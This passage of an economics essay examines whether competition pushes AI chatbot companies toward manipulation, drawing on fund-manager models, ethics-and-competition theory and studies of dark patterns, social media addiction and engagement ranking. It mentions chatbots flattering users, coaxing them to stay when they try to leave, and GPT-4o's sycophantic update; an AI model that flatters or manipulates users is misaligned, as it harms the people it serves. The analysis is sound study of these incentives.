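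The model's weak point is its assumption that these traders do not affect prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) showed that even a trader with almost no wealth can affect prices. In its example, such a trader roughly halves a share's price by buying claims that pay out mostly when the economy does badly. When overconfident traders move prices, they get worse terms on their own bets, which can make it hard for them to recover from losses.

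De Long and colleagues also argued that overconfident traders could thrive as a group even though each one's share of wealth eventually falls, because a lucky few would grow fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley replied that this works only with infinitely many traders. In the earlier example of 1,000 gambling funds, the expected number still open drops below one after 66 years. But both sides treat the population as fixed. If new gamblers keep arriving, gambling can remain common even though every gambler eventually fails.

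### What finance has tried against hidden risk

Fund companies can judge their managers over longer periods. Ma, Tang and Gomez (2016), in *Portfolio manager compensation and mutual fund performance*, collected the pay rules of more than 3,400 American mutual funds from 2006 to 2011. About 79% tied bonuses to the fund's performance, measured over periods from three months to ten years, with an average of three years. Among funds that invested in American shares, those with evaluation periods 1.2 years longer had risk-adjusted returns about 0.28 percentage points a year higher. Managers evaluated over longer periods also changed their funds' risk less during the year.

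The link may not be causal, since well-run companies might prefer longer evaluation periods. But it persisted when Ma and colleagues controlled for the performance of each company's other funds. Longer evaluation could also backfire if it protects managers who make little effort. The study measured ordinary changes in risk, and even a long evaluation can miss the risk of a rare collapse. A fund with a 10% yearly chance of collapse has a 73% chance of getting through a three-year evaluation without one.

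Support for delayed pay is mostly theoretical. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models managers who can secretly take any gamble. These managers take on hidden tail risk by selling insurance against disasters, and they add random noise to the returns so that investors cannot tell what they are doing. The temptation is greatest for impatient managers and for those who showed early promise and then disappointed.

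One common hedge fund contract pays a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak. In Makarov and Plantin's model, this removes the reason to gamble as long as investors don't add or withdraw money in response to returns. If they do, the contract no longer works in general, because a manager who gambles successfully also gets a bigger fund. Makarov and Plantin propose paying managers later, on dates that depend on their cumulative performance, since skill can eventually be distinguished from luck. Their managers may have real skill to prove. Foster and Young were less hopeful, because the fakers in their model have no skill and can game delayed pay as well.

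Investors who could see a fund's holdings would not have to infer its risk from its returns. Makarov and Plantin point out that hedge funds and banks' own trading desks did not have to publish their positions, and Foster and Young's proof does not rule out that disclosure would expose fakers. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures whether publishing positions reduces hidden risk.

### Comparing funds with chatbots

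An AI company or its backers may look at engagement the way an investor looks at a fund's past returns. Both figures can be high for reasons that will not last, but high engagement is weaker evidence that customers benefit than high returns are. A return is what the investor wanted, and anyone who leaves a gambling fund before it crashes keeps the money. Extra minutes with a chatbot have no such value in themselves, and in the farewell experiment, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

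Successful funds attract money much as popular chatbots attract users and investors, but growth affects the two differently. In Makarov and Plantin's model, a manager finds it harder to beat the market as the fund gets bigger, which limits how much the fund can grow because of a lucky record. A chatbot with more users brings in more revenue and more feedback for training. If it gained those users by flattering them, its developer could use the revenue and feedback to improve it, and it would then be hard to tell from its record how much of its success came from flattery and how much from quality.

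A fund's hidden risk is a loss that hasn't happened yet, and it becomes visible when the crash eventually comes. A chatbot's harm may already be happening without anyone measuring it. Some users might become lonelier over a year, or make worse decisions because the chatbot always agreed with them. They couldn't tell from their own experience what they would have been like without it, so to detect the harm, researchers have to compare them with similar people who didn't use the product.

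For an AI company, the closest equivalent of a crash is a scandal, a lawsuit or a ban. A fund that has sold insurance must pay whenever the disaster happens, but a scandal happens only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the product and persuades others to care. A company can therefore reduce its risk by making its product safer or by making the harm harder to discover.

### Where the comparison fails

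A crash destroys the fund that took the risk, but harm from a chatbot may fall entirely on its users or on third parties, such as the family of someone who acts on its bad advice. Suppose coaxing earns a company an extra $10 million a year and does $15 million of harm. If a third of that harm comes back to the company as lost customers and legal costs, the company still gains $5 million. Selection then favors coaxing even over the very long run, because there is no crash that would put the company out of business.

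Hidden risk also adds nothing to a fund's average return before fees, but manipulation may bring in revenue that the company would not otherwise earn. If it does, the company has a reason to manipulate even when investors fully understand the risk, so better information for investors would not be enough to stop it.

Blume and Easley's mechanism is also largely missing from the market for chatbots. In their model, every bad bet transfers wealth from mistaken traders to accurate ones, so mistaken beliefs lose influence over prices. A chatbot user who falls for flattery loses time, or perhaps good judgment, but can still pay for next month's subscription. Someone who sees through the flattery can decline to use the product, but then the company loses one customer and the skeptic gains no extra influence over the market. The skeptic's position resembles that of the accurate trader in the incomplete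 market, who could not bet against the optimist.

AI products also change in much less time than it takes to judge a fund. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name. Three years of user figures may cover several different products, none of them still available, so long evaluation periods are less useful for AI than for funds. A company can also introduce a fault into a product with an excellent record.

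However, outsiders can inspect a chatbot more easily than a hedge fund. De Freitas and colleagues measured how six apps responded to goodbyes using only ordinary conversations. An investor in a secretive fund has no equivalent test. Testing a chatbot this way does not require a long track record, though it can miss behavior that appears only after months of conversation or only with certain users.

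### When to expect drift or correction

Kelly's reasoning also applies to a coaxing chatbot whose steady growth an occasional scandal interrupts. Let a be its monthly growth advantage over a plain rival, q the monthly chance of a scandal and L the share of its users that a scandal drives away. In the long run the coaxing chatbot gains on its rival if:

ln(1 + a) > q × ln(1 ÷ (1 − L))

In the earlier example, a 2% advantage only just made up for losing half the users every three years. If a scandal drives away only a tenth of the users, the same chatbot can have one every six months and still win. Only the loss relative to the rival matters, so a scandal that drives the same share of users away from every chatbot leaves market shares unchanged.

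The comparison with funds therefore predicts a drift toward manipulation when the gains appear every month in the figures that investors watch, while the harm is slow, hard to trace or falls on someone else. The drift is stronger if investors spread their money over many companies, because an investor with small stakes in a hundred apps can accept most of them failing if a few grow very large, whereas a founder with one app may fear ruin. Spreading the money doesn't protect investors from a single law or app-store rule that would close all the apps at once.

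Correction is more likely when the company responsible bears losses that are large compared with its gains. It is also more likely when buyers can test a product before choosing it and can easily leave it. Even a permanent ban on one product may not end the practice if new apps can copy it faster than regulators or app stores can remove them.

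## Whether competition lowers the ethical standards of firms

Selection can make manipulation common even if no company changes its behavior. Companies also change, and a new rival may push an honest one to do things it used to refuse to do. Economists disagree about whether competition generally has this effect.

### How competition can spread misconduct

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people often blame greed for misconduct that competition has spread. Suppose one shoe manufacturer hires children, who cost less than adults. It can then cut its prices, and other manufacturers must match them or lose sales. Their owners may hate child labor, but Shleifer treats ethical conduct as something owners buy less of when their incomes fall. As prices and profits drop, fewer owners are willing to pay the extra cost of hiring only adults.

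Shleifer gives similar accounts of bribery, executive pay, manipulated earnings and universities' commercial ventures. The earnings case is the closest to AI. During the technology bubble, companies competed for investors' money as well as for customers. A company that reported inflated profits could sell its shares for more, which made it cheaper to buy other companies and hire good staff. An honest company might run out of money or lose its independence before investors learned which figures were real. AI companies that depend on investment have a similar reason to push up the user figures that investors watch.

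Shleifer argues that appeals to conscience rarely stop unethical conduct driven by competition, except at companies with money to spare. Protesters can persuade Nike not to use child labor because its brand earns it extra profit, but a subcontractor that barely breaks even cannot afford to give it up. Governments also struggle to stop cost-cutting practices by banning them. Shleifer still expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct through both laws and private choices.

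Shleifer illustrates the argument with cases but does not test it. Its central premise is that wealthier people are more ethical, which Thanassoulis (2023) calls debatable in *Competition and Misconduct*.

### Why the number of rivals may not matter

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) reaches a different conclusion, using a model in which owners care about both profit and the good or harm their products do. Each company chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct. Customers may like ethical conduct, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do, or dislike it, as patients who want an easy opioid prescription do. They respond to price and conduct combined in a "net price", which is the actual price plus the amount, in money, by which the company's conduct makes the product less attractive to them.

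A company then chooses the level of conduct at which:

α × W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

- a is how ethical the company's conduct is. A higher number means better conduct.
- W(a) is the benefit to society from each unit sold, and W′(a) is how much that benefit grows when conduct improves slightly.
- α is the weight the owner gives to society's benefit relative to profit. It is zero for an owner who cares only about money.
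- c(a) is the cost of producing a unit, and c′(a) is how much that cost rises when conduct improves slightly.
- φ(a) is the amount that conduct adds to the net price. φ′(a) is how far the company must cut its actual price to keep its customers when conduct improves slightly. If customers like better conduct, φ′(a) is negative and the company can raise its price.

The left side is what slightly better conduct is worth to the owner, and the right side is what it costs, both per unit sold. Neither depends on how many rivals the company has or how easily its customers switch. Dewatripont and Tirole call this an irrelevance result.

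Competition need not make a company less willing to give up something its customers want for ethical reasons. A company with many rivals loses more customers when it does this, but it also earns less from each one. Suppose a chatbot company could tone down flattery that its subscribers value at 10 cents a month. With few rivals, it might earn a profit of $20 a month on each subscriber and lose one subscriber in 200, which costs it 10 cents a month per original subscriber. With many rivals, it might earn only $2 on each and lose one in 20, for the same cost. The costs match because a company that sets its price to maximize profit earns a tenth as much per subscriber when its customers are ten times as ready to leave. In either market, the owner will tone down the flattery only if doing so is worth more to them than 10 cents a month per subscriber.

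The result holds if owners care about harm in proportion to the number of customers affected, if companies can change their prices freely, and if the cost of better conduct grows in proportion to sales. The condition about costs fits a shoe factory, which pays adult wages on every pair, better than it fits an AI company. Testing a model for sycophancy costs roughly the same whether a million people use it or a billion. In Dewatripont and Tirole's more general formula, the relevant cost is the added cost per unit sold. A $10 million testing program costs 10 cents per user at a company with 100 million users and $10 per user at a company with one million. If competition splits the market among smaller companies, each has more reason to skip the tests.

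The irrelevance result also does not show that markets produce good conduct. If subscribers like flattery and owners don't care, a monopoly will flatter subscribers as much as fifty competing firms would. Ponthière and Stevens (2024) make this point in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, and add that people may not act on their values when they shop. They cite a German study in which some people who said they cared about the welfare of farm animals would not pay more for it. If customers' purchases only partly reflect their values, companies behave worse at every level of competition.

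### When companies cannot compete on price

Suppose the chatbot company cannot change its price and still earns $20 per subscriber when it has many rivals. If toning down the flattery drives away one subscriber in 20, the company loses $1 per original subscriber, instead of the 10 cents it would lose if it earned $2 per subscriber. Only an owner who cares a great deal about ethics will make that change. Dewatripont and Tirole find that, when prices are fixed, competition makes conduct worse if misconduct attracts customers and better if ethical conduct does.

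Many people use chatbots for free, so companies cannot easily compete for them by cutting prices. A company can offer higher usage limits or fewer ads, which work much like a price cut. But once it has offered as much of these as it can afford, flattery may be one of the few ways left to attract users.

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State is a real market with fixed prices. Private garages do the tests, and drivers want to pass however much their cars emit. A garage that passes a car may win repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. Mechanics can cheat by temporarily adjusting the car or by testing a different one in its place. In 2001, undercover auditors in Salt Lake City, Utah, caught nearly 10% of garages swapping cars.

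*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses data from about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York facilities. Facilities with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Leniency increased with each additional rival up to the sixth, but by less each time. Facilities with more rivals were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New facilities responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, perhaps because they could not attract their first customers with low prices. Facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

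Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that cleaner cars explain the higher pass rates in areas with many garages. Cleaner cars would not explain why competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, or why nearby facilities made a difference only if they could take customers away.

In this market the customer wants the misconduct, which harms everyone who breathes the air. Someone who picks a chatbot because it always agrees with them is like the driver, although much of the later harm may fall on that user. Someone whose chatbot coaxes them to stay when they try to leave is less like the driver, who knows what the garage is doing and goes there for it. The study is therefore better evidence about flattery than about coaxing. It also does not contradict the irrelevance result for markets where companies can change their prices.

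### Companies with stronger scruples than their rivals

Even with flexible prices, competition can lower the standards of a company that cares much more about ethics than its rivals do. Such a company wants to win customers from those rivals and may be willing to charge less than its costs to get them. But unless somebody covers the losses, it cannot keep its price below cost, and once its price is down to cost, it can keep customers only by lowering its standards.

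Dewatripont and Tirole show that if misconduct attracts customers, intense competition pushes every company toward the conduct of the least ethical profit-seeking one. In a market that contains only nonprofits, all of them choose the conduct that is best for society, but under intense competition, a single profit-seeking entrant causes them all to lower their standards to match its own. As real-world support, they cite a study of American hospitals, which found that nonprofit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them.

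Ponthière and Stevens work through an example with two companies and customers who like ethical conduct. One company has no moral concerns and chooses a conduct level of 1, which is just what customers will pay for. The other has moral concerns of its own and would choose 1.75. As competition makes it harder to break even, its conduct falls toward its rival's:

| Competition | Ethical company's conduct | Weight its own values still carry |
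|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.75 | 100% |
| Moderate | 1.57 | 72% |
| Strong | 1.34 | 39% |
| Very strong | 1.11 | 11% |

Customers' values keep their full weight throughout. Competition therefore drives out the company's conscience but not its customers' preferences.

AI companies that lose money can maintain ethical standards for as long as their investors will pay for them. Dewatripont and Tirole acknowledge that some investors finance virtuous conduct at a loss, but regard these cases as exceptions. If an AI company's investors began to insist on profit, it would move down the table even if the number of its rivals stayed the same.

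The ethical company can attract more customers than any of its rivals if most of them are unethical and competition is mild enough for it to stay profitable. It sees each customer it wins as a person spared from worse treatment, so it cuts its price further than a company that cares less.

### Manipulation that users cannot see

Dewatripont and Tirole's main model assumes that customers can observe how each company behaves. In an appendix, they suppose instead that customers learn the truth only sometimes, for instance through a scandal. Customers who like ethical conduct then have less influence, but the number of rivals still makes no difference.

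Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, get a different answer by assuming that customers know only how an industry behaves on average. They point out that the Volkswagen emissions scandal damaged the reputation of the whole car industry. With n companies, one company's improvement raises the average by only 1/n as much, so the last term of the equation shrinks from φ′(a) to φ′(average a) ÷ n.

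Suppose subscribers attribute each company's conduct to the whole industry, and would pay $3 more a month if they knew that chatbots did not manipulate them. A monopolist that reforms can raise its price by $3. If one of three companies reforms, all three can charge only $1 more. If one of 30 reforms, each can charge only 10 cents more. More competition therefore makes conduct worse when customers value ethical conduct. It makes conduct better when customers want misconduct, because a company's misconduct does little to attract them to that company rather than its rivals.

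The more hopeful half of the result does not apply to a chatbot that manipulates people without their noticing, because the manipulation still affects them and the company keeps the whole gain. Dewatripont and Tirole allow for such customers, giving the example of misleading advertising, which raises demand because buyers don't see through it.

Together, the two models give a bleaker prediction than either does alone. Suppose coaxing earns a company $1.50 a month per subscriber, and subscribers would pay $3 more for chatbots they could trust. A monopolist earns more without coaxing. But if there are three companies, one that stops coaxing on its own loses $1.50 per subscriber and gains only $1, a third of the $3. All three therefore coax, although each would earn $1.50 more per subscriber if they all stopped.

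Baland and Ferroni suggest labels, like those on fair-trade goods, as one remedy. Outsiders can already test chatbots, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, and a company whose good results became widely known could keep more of the reward for its restraint. Shared ownership also helps in Baland and Ferroni's model. If each of 30 companies counted a fifth of its rivals' profits as its own, the reward for reform in the example would rise from 10 cents to 68 cents. Collusion would not help, because customers would still be unable to tell the companies apart.

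### Misconduct after the sale

In Thanassoulis's model, customers choose a company by its price, and the company then secretly decides whether to mistreat them. Chatbot subscribers are in a similar position, since a company can change the chatbot after they sign up.

Misconduct brings in extra profit on each customer, but it troubles the manager's conscience and risks a fine proportional to the company's profits. When new rivals enter and the company loses customers, the extra profit, the burden on the manager's conscience and the expected fine all shrink at the same rate, so the loss of customers doesn't affect whether the manager chooses misconduct. Competition affects that choice by changing the profit the company makes on each remaining customer.

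Suppose a practice adds $1 of profit per customer but carries an 8% chance that a regulator will take all the company's profits. A company that honestly earns $2 per customer can expect $2.76 (92% of $3) with the practice, so it gains by adopting it. A company that honestly earns $20 can expect $19.32 (92% of $21), so it does better by staying honest.

In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, companies respond to new rivals by cutting prices. Their margins shrink, so they have less to lose and misconduct increases. In a niche market, they raise prices for the loyal customers who remain, so they have more to lose and behave better. American credit cards are one example of a niche market. Hundreds of banks issue them, yet interest rates have stayed well above what the banks pay for funds.

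Thanassoulis also distinguishes between two ways managers react to misconduct. They may calmly weigh the harm from some misconduct against the gain. Other misconduct disgusts them, just as much when it harms ten customers as when it harms ten thousand. In a crowded market, each company is too small to earn enough from this second kind of misconduct to overcome its manager's disgust.

| Market and type of misconduct | Few companies | Many companies |
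|---|---|---|
| Mass market, calm weighing | Clean | Misconduct |
| Niche market, calm weighing | Misconduct | Clean |
| Mass market, gut reaction | Clean | Clean |
| Niche market, gut reaction | Misconduct | Clean |

With an intermediate number of companies, misconduct can occur in mass markets even when it provokes a gut reaction. These predictions assume that enough customers fail to expect the misconduct, or that it does them limited harm. If customers were fully alert to very harmful misconduct, they would distrust low prices and the market would stay free of it.

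Scandals have occurred in both crowded and concentrated markets. In Britain, 6,619 firms were active in the payment protection insurance market in 2008, and misselling led to penalties of tens of billions of pounds. Only 7 to 18 banks set LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that was the subject of another scandal.

General assistants probably resemble a mass market if customers see them as interchangeable. A companion app whose users are attached to one character may be closer to a niche. The model would then predict that new rivals worsen the conduct of general assistants and improve that of companion apps. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, which depends on a real risk of punishment. Without that risk, a companion app has no reason to avoid misconduct, however much it earns per user.

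Thanassoulis guesses that money laundering provokes a gut reaction and that selling people unsuitable products does not, but calls the classification an open question. Training an AI model could make that classification harder. A writer might refuse to script a goodbye that makes a lonely person feel guilty, but a team that rewards a model for longer conversations may produce the same goodbye without anyone having read it, so no one feels revulsion.

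Good conduct can also spread between rivals. In a version of the model with two companies in a mass market, when one company becomes more ethical, it raises its price because it earns less from misconduct. Its rival can then raise its price too, and behaves better because it now has more to lose if a regulator catches it misbehaving.

### Experiments on competition and morality

Experimenters can change the amount of competition directly instead of comparing markets that differ in many ways. Dewatripont and Tirole discuss an experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao in which sellers set prices and chose between a clean product and a cheaper, polluting one. Consistent with the irrelevance result, more competition did not reduce participants' concern for the outsiders whom the pollution harmed.

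In an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech, participants could either keep €10 or give it up to save a mouse. When the mouse would survive only if all eight members of a group gave up their money, many more participants kept it than when one person's decision determined whether the mouse survived. Participants could not set prices, and Dewatripont and Tirole see a resemblance to markets with fixed prices. But the experiment involved no market, and it varied how much each person's choice mattered rather than how hard they competed.

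Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much the measured effect of competition depends on the experiment's design. They invited research teams to propose designs, picked 45 of the 95 proposals at random and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, about 54% of people under competition would behave less morally than the typical person without it, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

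The results also varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects differed by about 1.6 times the typical standard error (the uncertainty in a single design's result). One experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general, even if it has many participants. The participants were also individuals making choices online, and none had to keep a company in business.

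## What competition did to mobile apps and social media

Mobile apps and social networks have competed for people's attention for about two decades, so their history is the closest guide to how competition might affect chatbots. But many studies of them only count manipulative designs or measure how a design affects use. Testing the effect of competition requires comparing what companies do when they have more or fewer rivals.

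### Deceptive designs in popular apps

Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, looked for deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, in 240 apps: the 30 top trending free apps in each of eight categories on Google's US app store in July 2019. Two researchers divided up the apps and recorded themselves using each one for ten minutes, during which they opened an account, looked through the settings and shopped up to the point of payment. They then reviewed the recordings together. They found at least one deceptive design in 95% of the apps, with an average of at least seven per app.

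The count included any design that seemed to benefit the app rather than the user. It therefore covered some mild designs, such as an ad with a very small close button, along with more serious ones, such as slipping unwanted items into a shopping basket. But it missed some serious designs, such as a free trial that quietly turns into a paid subscription, because ten minutes of use without a purchase is too short to catch them.

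Other counts vary widely. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024) cites one survey that found deceptive designs on 11.1% of about 11,000 shopping sites and another that found an average of 3.9 per app in 200 popular Japanese apps. *Understanding the Sneaky Patterns of Pop-up Windows in the Mobile Ecosystem* (2025) found deceptive pop-ups more often in Chinese apps than in others, especially in promotions. These studies measure prevalence, and their methods differ too much for the figures to show a trend.

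Nor does the 95% figure show that deceptive designs made the apps popular. Google has said that downloads and engagement affect its trending list, so the sample contains only apps that were already succeeding. Suppose the 240 apps had competed with 10,000 others that never became popular. Whether the designs helped would depend on how many of the unpopular apps also used them:

| Share of unpopular apps with deceptive designs | Chance of success with them | Chance of success without them |
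|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 2.3% | 10.7% |

The audit result is consistent with deceptive designs making an app almost five times as likely to succeed or almost five times less likely. Even a full comparison with unpopular apps would leave some doubt about whether the designs caused the success. Developers might add pushy ads only after their app has an audience, or copy them from a market leader that succeeded for other reasons.

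An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning designs at random. Di Geronimo and colleagues describe one by Luguri and Strahilevitz, who offered people a fake data protection plan. When the choice was plain, 11% accepted. When the screen recommended accepting and hid the refusal behind "Other options", 26% did. A more aggressive version made people who declined read about identity theft and wait ten seconds, and 42% accepted. Deceptive designs can win sales, but the experiment doesn't show whether a company that used them would keep its customers.

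Customers can punish a company for a deceptive design only if they notice it. Di Geronimo and colleagues also showed 589 people examples from the apps. Most did not recognize the deceptive designs, though people did better after being told about the issue. Baland and Ferroni's model predicts that a company gains little from reforming alone in a situation close to this one.

### Time that people did not mean to spend

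An app can also hold people's attention without deceiving them, if they find it hard to stop using it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 to measure how much social media use comes from this difficulty. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook ads and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

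For three weeks, the researchers paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still spent 12 fewer minutes a day on the apps than the control group. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that use today leads to more use later.

The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and once people reached it, the tool blocked the app. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they expected to stick to their plans.

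Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to both results. They estimated that people would use social media 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This is larger than the effect of the time limits because it covers all the overuse in the model, including habits built up by earlier overuse. The effect varied widely between people, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

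The participants were not typical of American adults, and adjusting the sample to match the population raised the estimate. Short videos have also become much more popular since 2020. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, so the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

A company that sells advertising earns as much from those 48 minutes as from any others. If the estimate held for its own app, the company would lose almost a third of the time it sells by curing its users' overuse. The finding suggests that companies funded by advertising gain from making products that are hard to put down, and a court decision in March 2026 held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. But the experiment measured only how much people used the apps, not how the apps fared against rivals.

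People were willing to pay for limits on their use, so a rival could in theory attract them by helping them stop. But *Digital Addiction* (2022) found evidence that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems and give little thought to how habits form, so they will undervalue a product that helps.

People who overuse social media may still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the value a single platform gives its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. However, the estimates of value usually measure what people would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays.

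### Apps that users would pay to remove

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that studied what social media would be worth if other people left too. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that they would later draw a random sum of money and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it.

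Students who used TikTok or Instagram put a value on giving it up for four weeks in three situations:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| The student leaves and some others leave too | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| All participating students on campus leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

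These are averages. In the last situation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. The Instagram average is still negative, so the minority who wanted it gone must have felt more strongly than those who wanted to keep it. Students who did not use the platforms were willing to pay even more than users to have everyone leave.

The TikTok figures show how a product can succeed even though its users wish it did not exist. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user. That user would pay $24 to bring it about, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. The user would need to be paid $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, so being the only one off TikTok is worth $55 less, or −$79. The average student is therefore better off joining once the others have, but would be better off still if nobody had.

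Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The first people to join a new platform generally like it, since too few people use it for anyone to feel left out. As it grows, staying away becomes more unpleasant, until people who never wanted the platform sign up. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without Maps, a non-social app included for comparison.

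A company in this position can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and that X doesn't show them full threads. Neither practice improves the product for people who have an account.

The size of the effect is less certain for TikTok than the dollar figures suggest. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok's users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of Instagram's. College students may also feel more pressure to join than older adults. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the problem because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.

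The experiment measured what platforms are worth to people but did not vary the number of competing platforms. It shows that a large user base is poor evidence that users benefit, but not that competition made the platforms worse. Bursztyn and colleagues think splitting the market among more platforms might not help, because students might then feel obliged to join several.

Someone who talks to a chatbot in private puts less pressure on others to join than someone who posts on Instagram. But a similar trap could form where people compete. A student who wishes that nobody wrote essays with a chatbot may use one anyway because their classmates do.

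### What engagement ranking selects

Posts also compete for attention within each social network. Its ranking system predicts which posts a user will respond to and shows those first.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

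Twitter's ranking favored angry posts by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political posts. It also favored posts that were hostile to the other political side, and people felt worse about that side after reading the posts Twitter chose. When asked whether they wanted to see more posts like these, people rated Twitter's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest posts, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower.

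Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranking. A company that chose between the two feeds by time spent would therefore keep the ranking, even though users barely preferred it overall and disliked the political posts it selected. This evidence concerns selection within one company, and it suggests that optimizing for engagement does harm whether or not a rival is doing the same.

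Asking users what they want would solve only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users also saw fewer posts from the other side. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, because users' own ratings of its answers probably amplified its flattery.

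A more recent experiment casts doubt on how much companies gain from engagement ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for the social network Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them during the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post a lot.

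Before the election, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed, and afterward it contained almost 80% more. But the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the milder feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

If the same held on larger networks, a company could drop the harmful ranking and lose nothing, and a rival with a milder feed might even attract the company's users. But Twitter's tests found a rise in time spent on the site, which can happen without people posting or liking more. Bluesky's users also lean left, and two months may be too short to see who leaves. Other recent work links engagement to worse content. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports a browser-extension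 experiment in which toxic posts increased engagement. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, describes a study of seven platforms in which lower-quality news attracted more engagement.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook's internal documents show how a large company weighed harm against engagement. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses them to describe how Facebook changed its News Feed ranking in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve users' well-being by showing them more from friends and family, and expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and shares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop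 using Facebook altogether.

The new system scored each post by the interactions it produced. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook then adjusted the score for how well the people knew each other, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers. Ten long, furious comments from strangers would earn a post 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, the same as a dog photo with 90 likes at full value.

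Publishers and politicians noticed the effects of the change. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that the online publisher's most divisive material was spreading while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but "you use what works".

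These accounts come from the parties themselves, which may have found it convenient to blame Facebook. The change also did not always bring more readers to the most partisan publishers. In the first half of 2018, traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart fell by 46%, compared with 12% for ABC News. The evidence that publishers and parties felt pressure to post angrier material is stronger than the evidence that the angriest of them grew.

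The change worked for Facebook. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note that listed time spent looking at the News Feed among the figures that rose. But many users told Facebook in surveys that the quality of their feeds had declined.

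Facebook's staff proposed several remedies, including removing the boost that the ranking system gave to posts it expected long chains of people to share. Facebook did this for political and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it significantly reduced the interactions that the ranking was meant to increase. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

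Facebook disputed that the change had divided people, noting that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. This is a reasonable objection to blaming Facebook for polarization as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by the company's own researchers that the ranking rewarded outrage.

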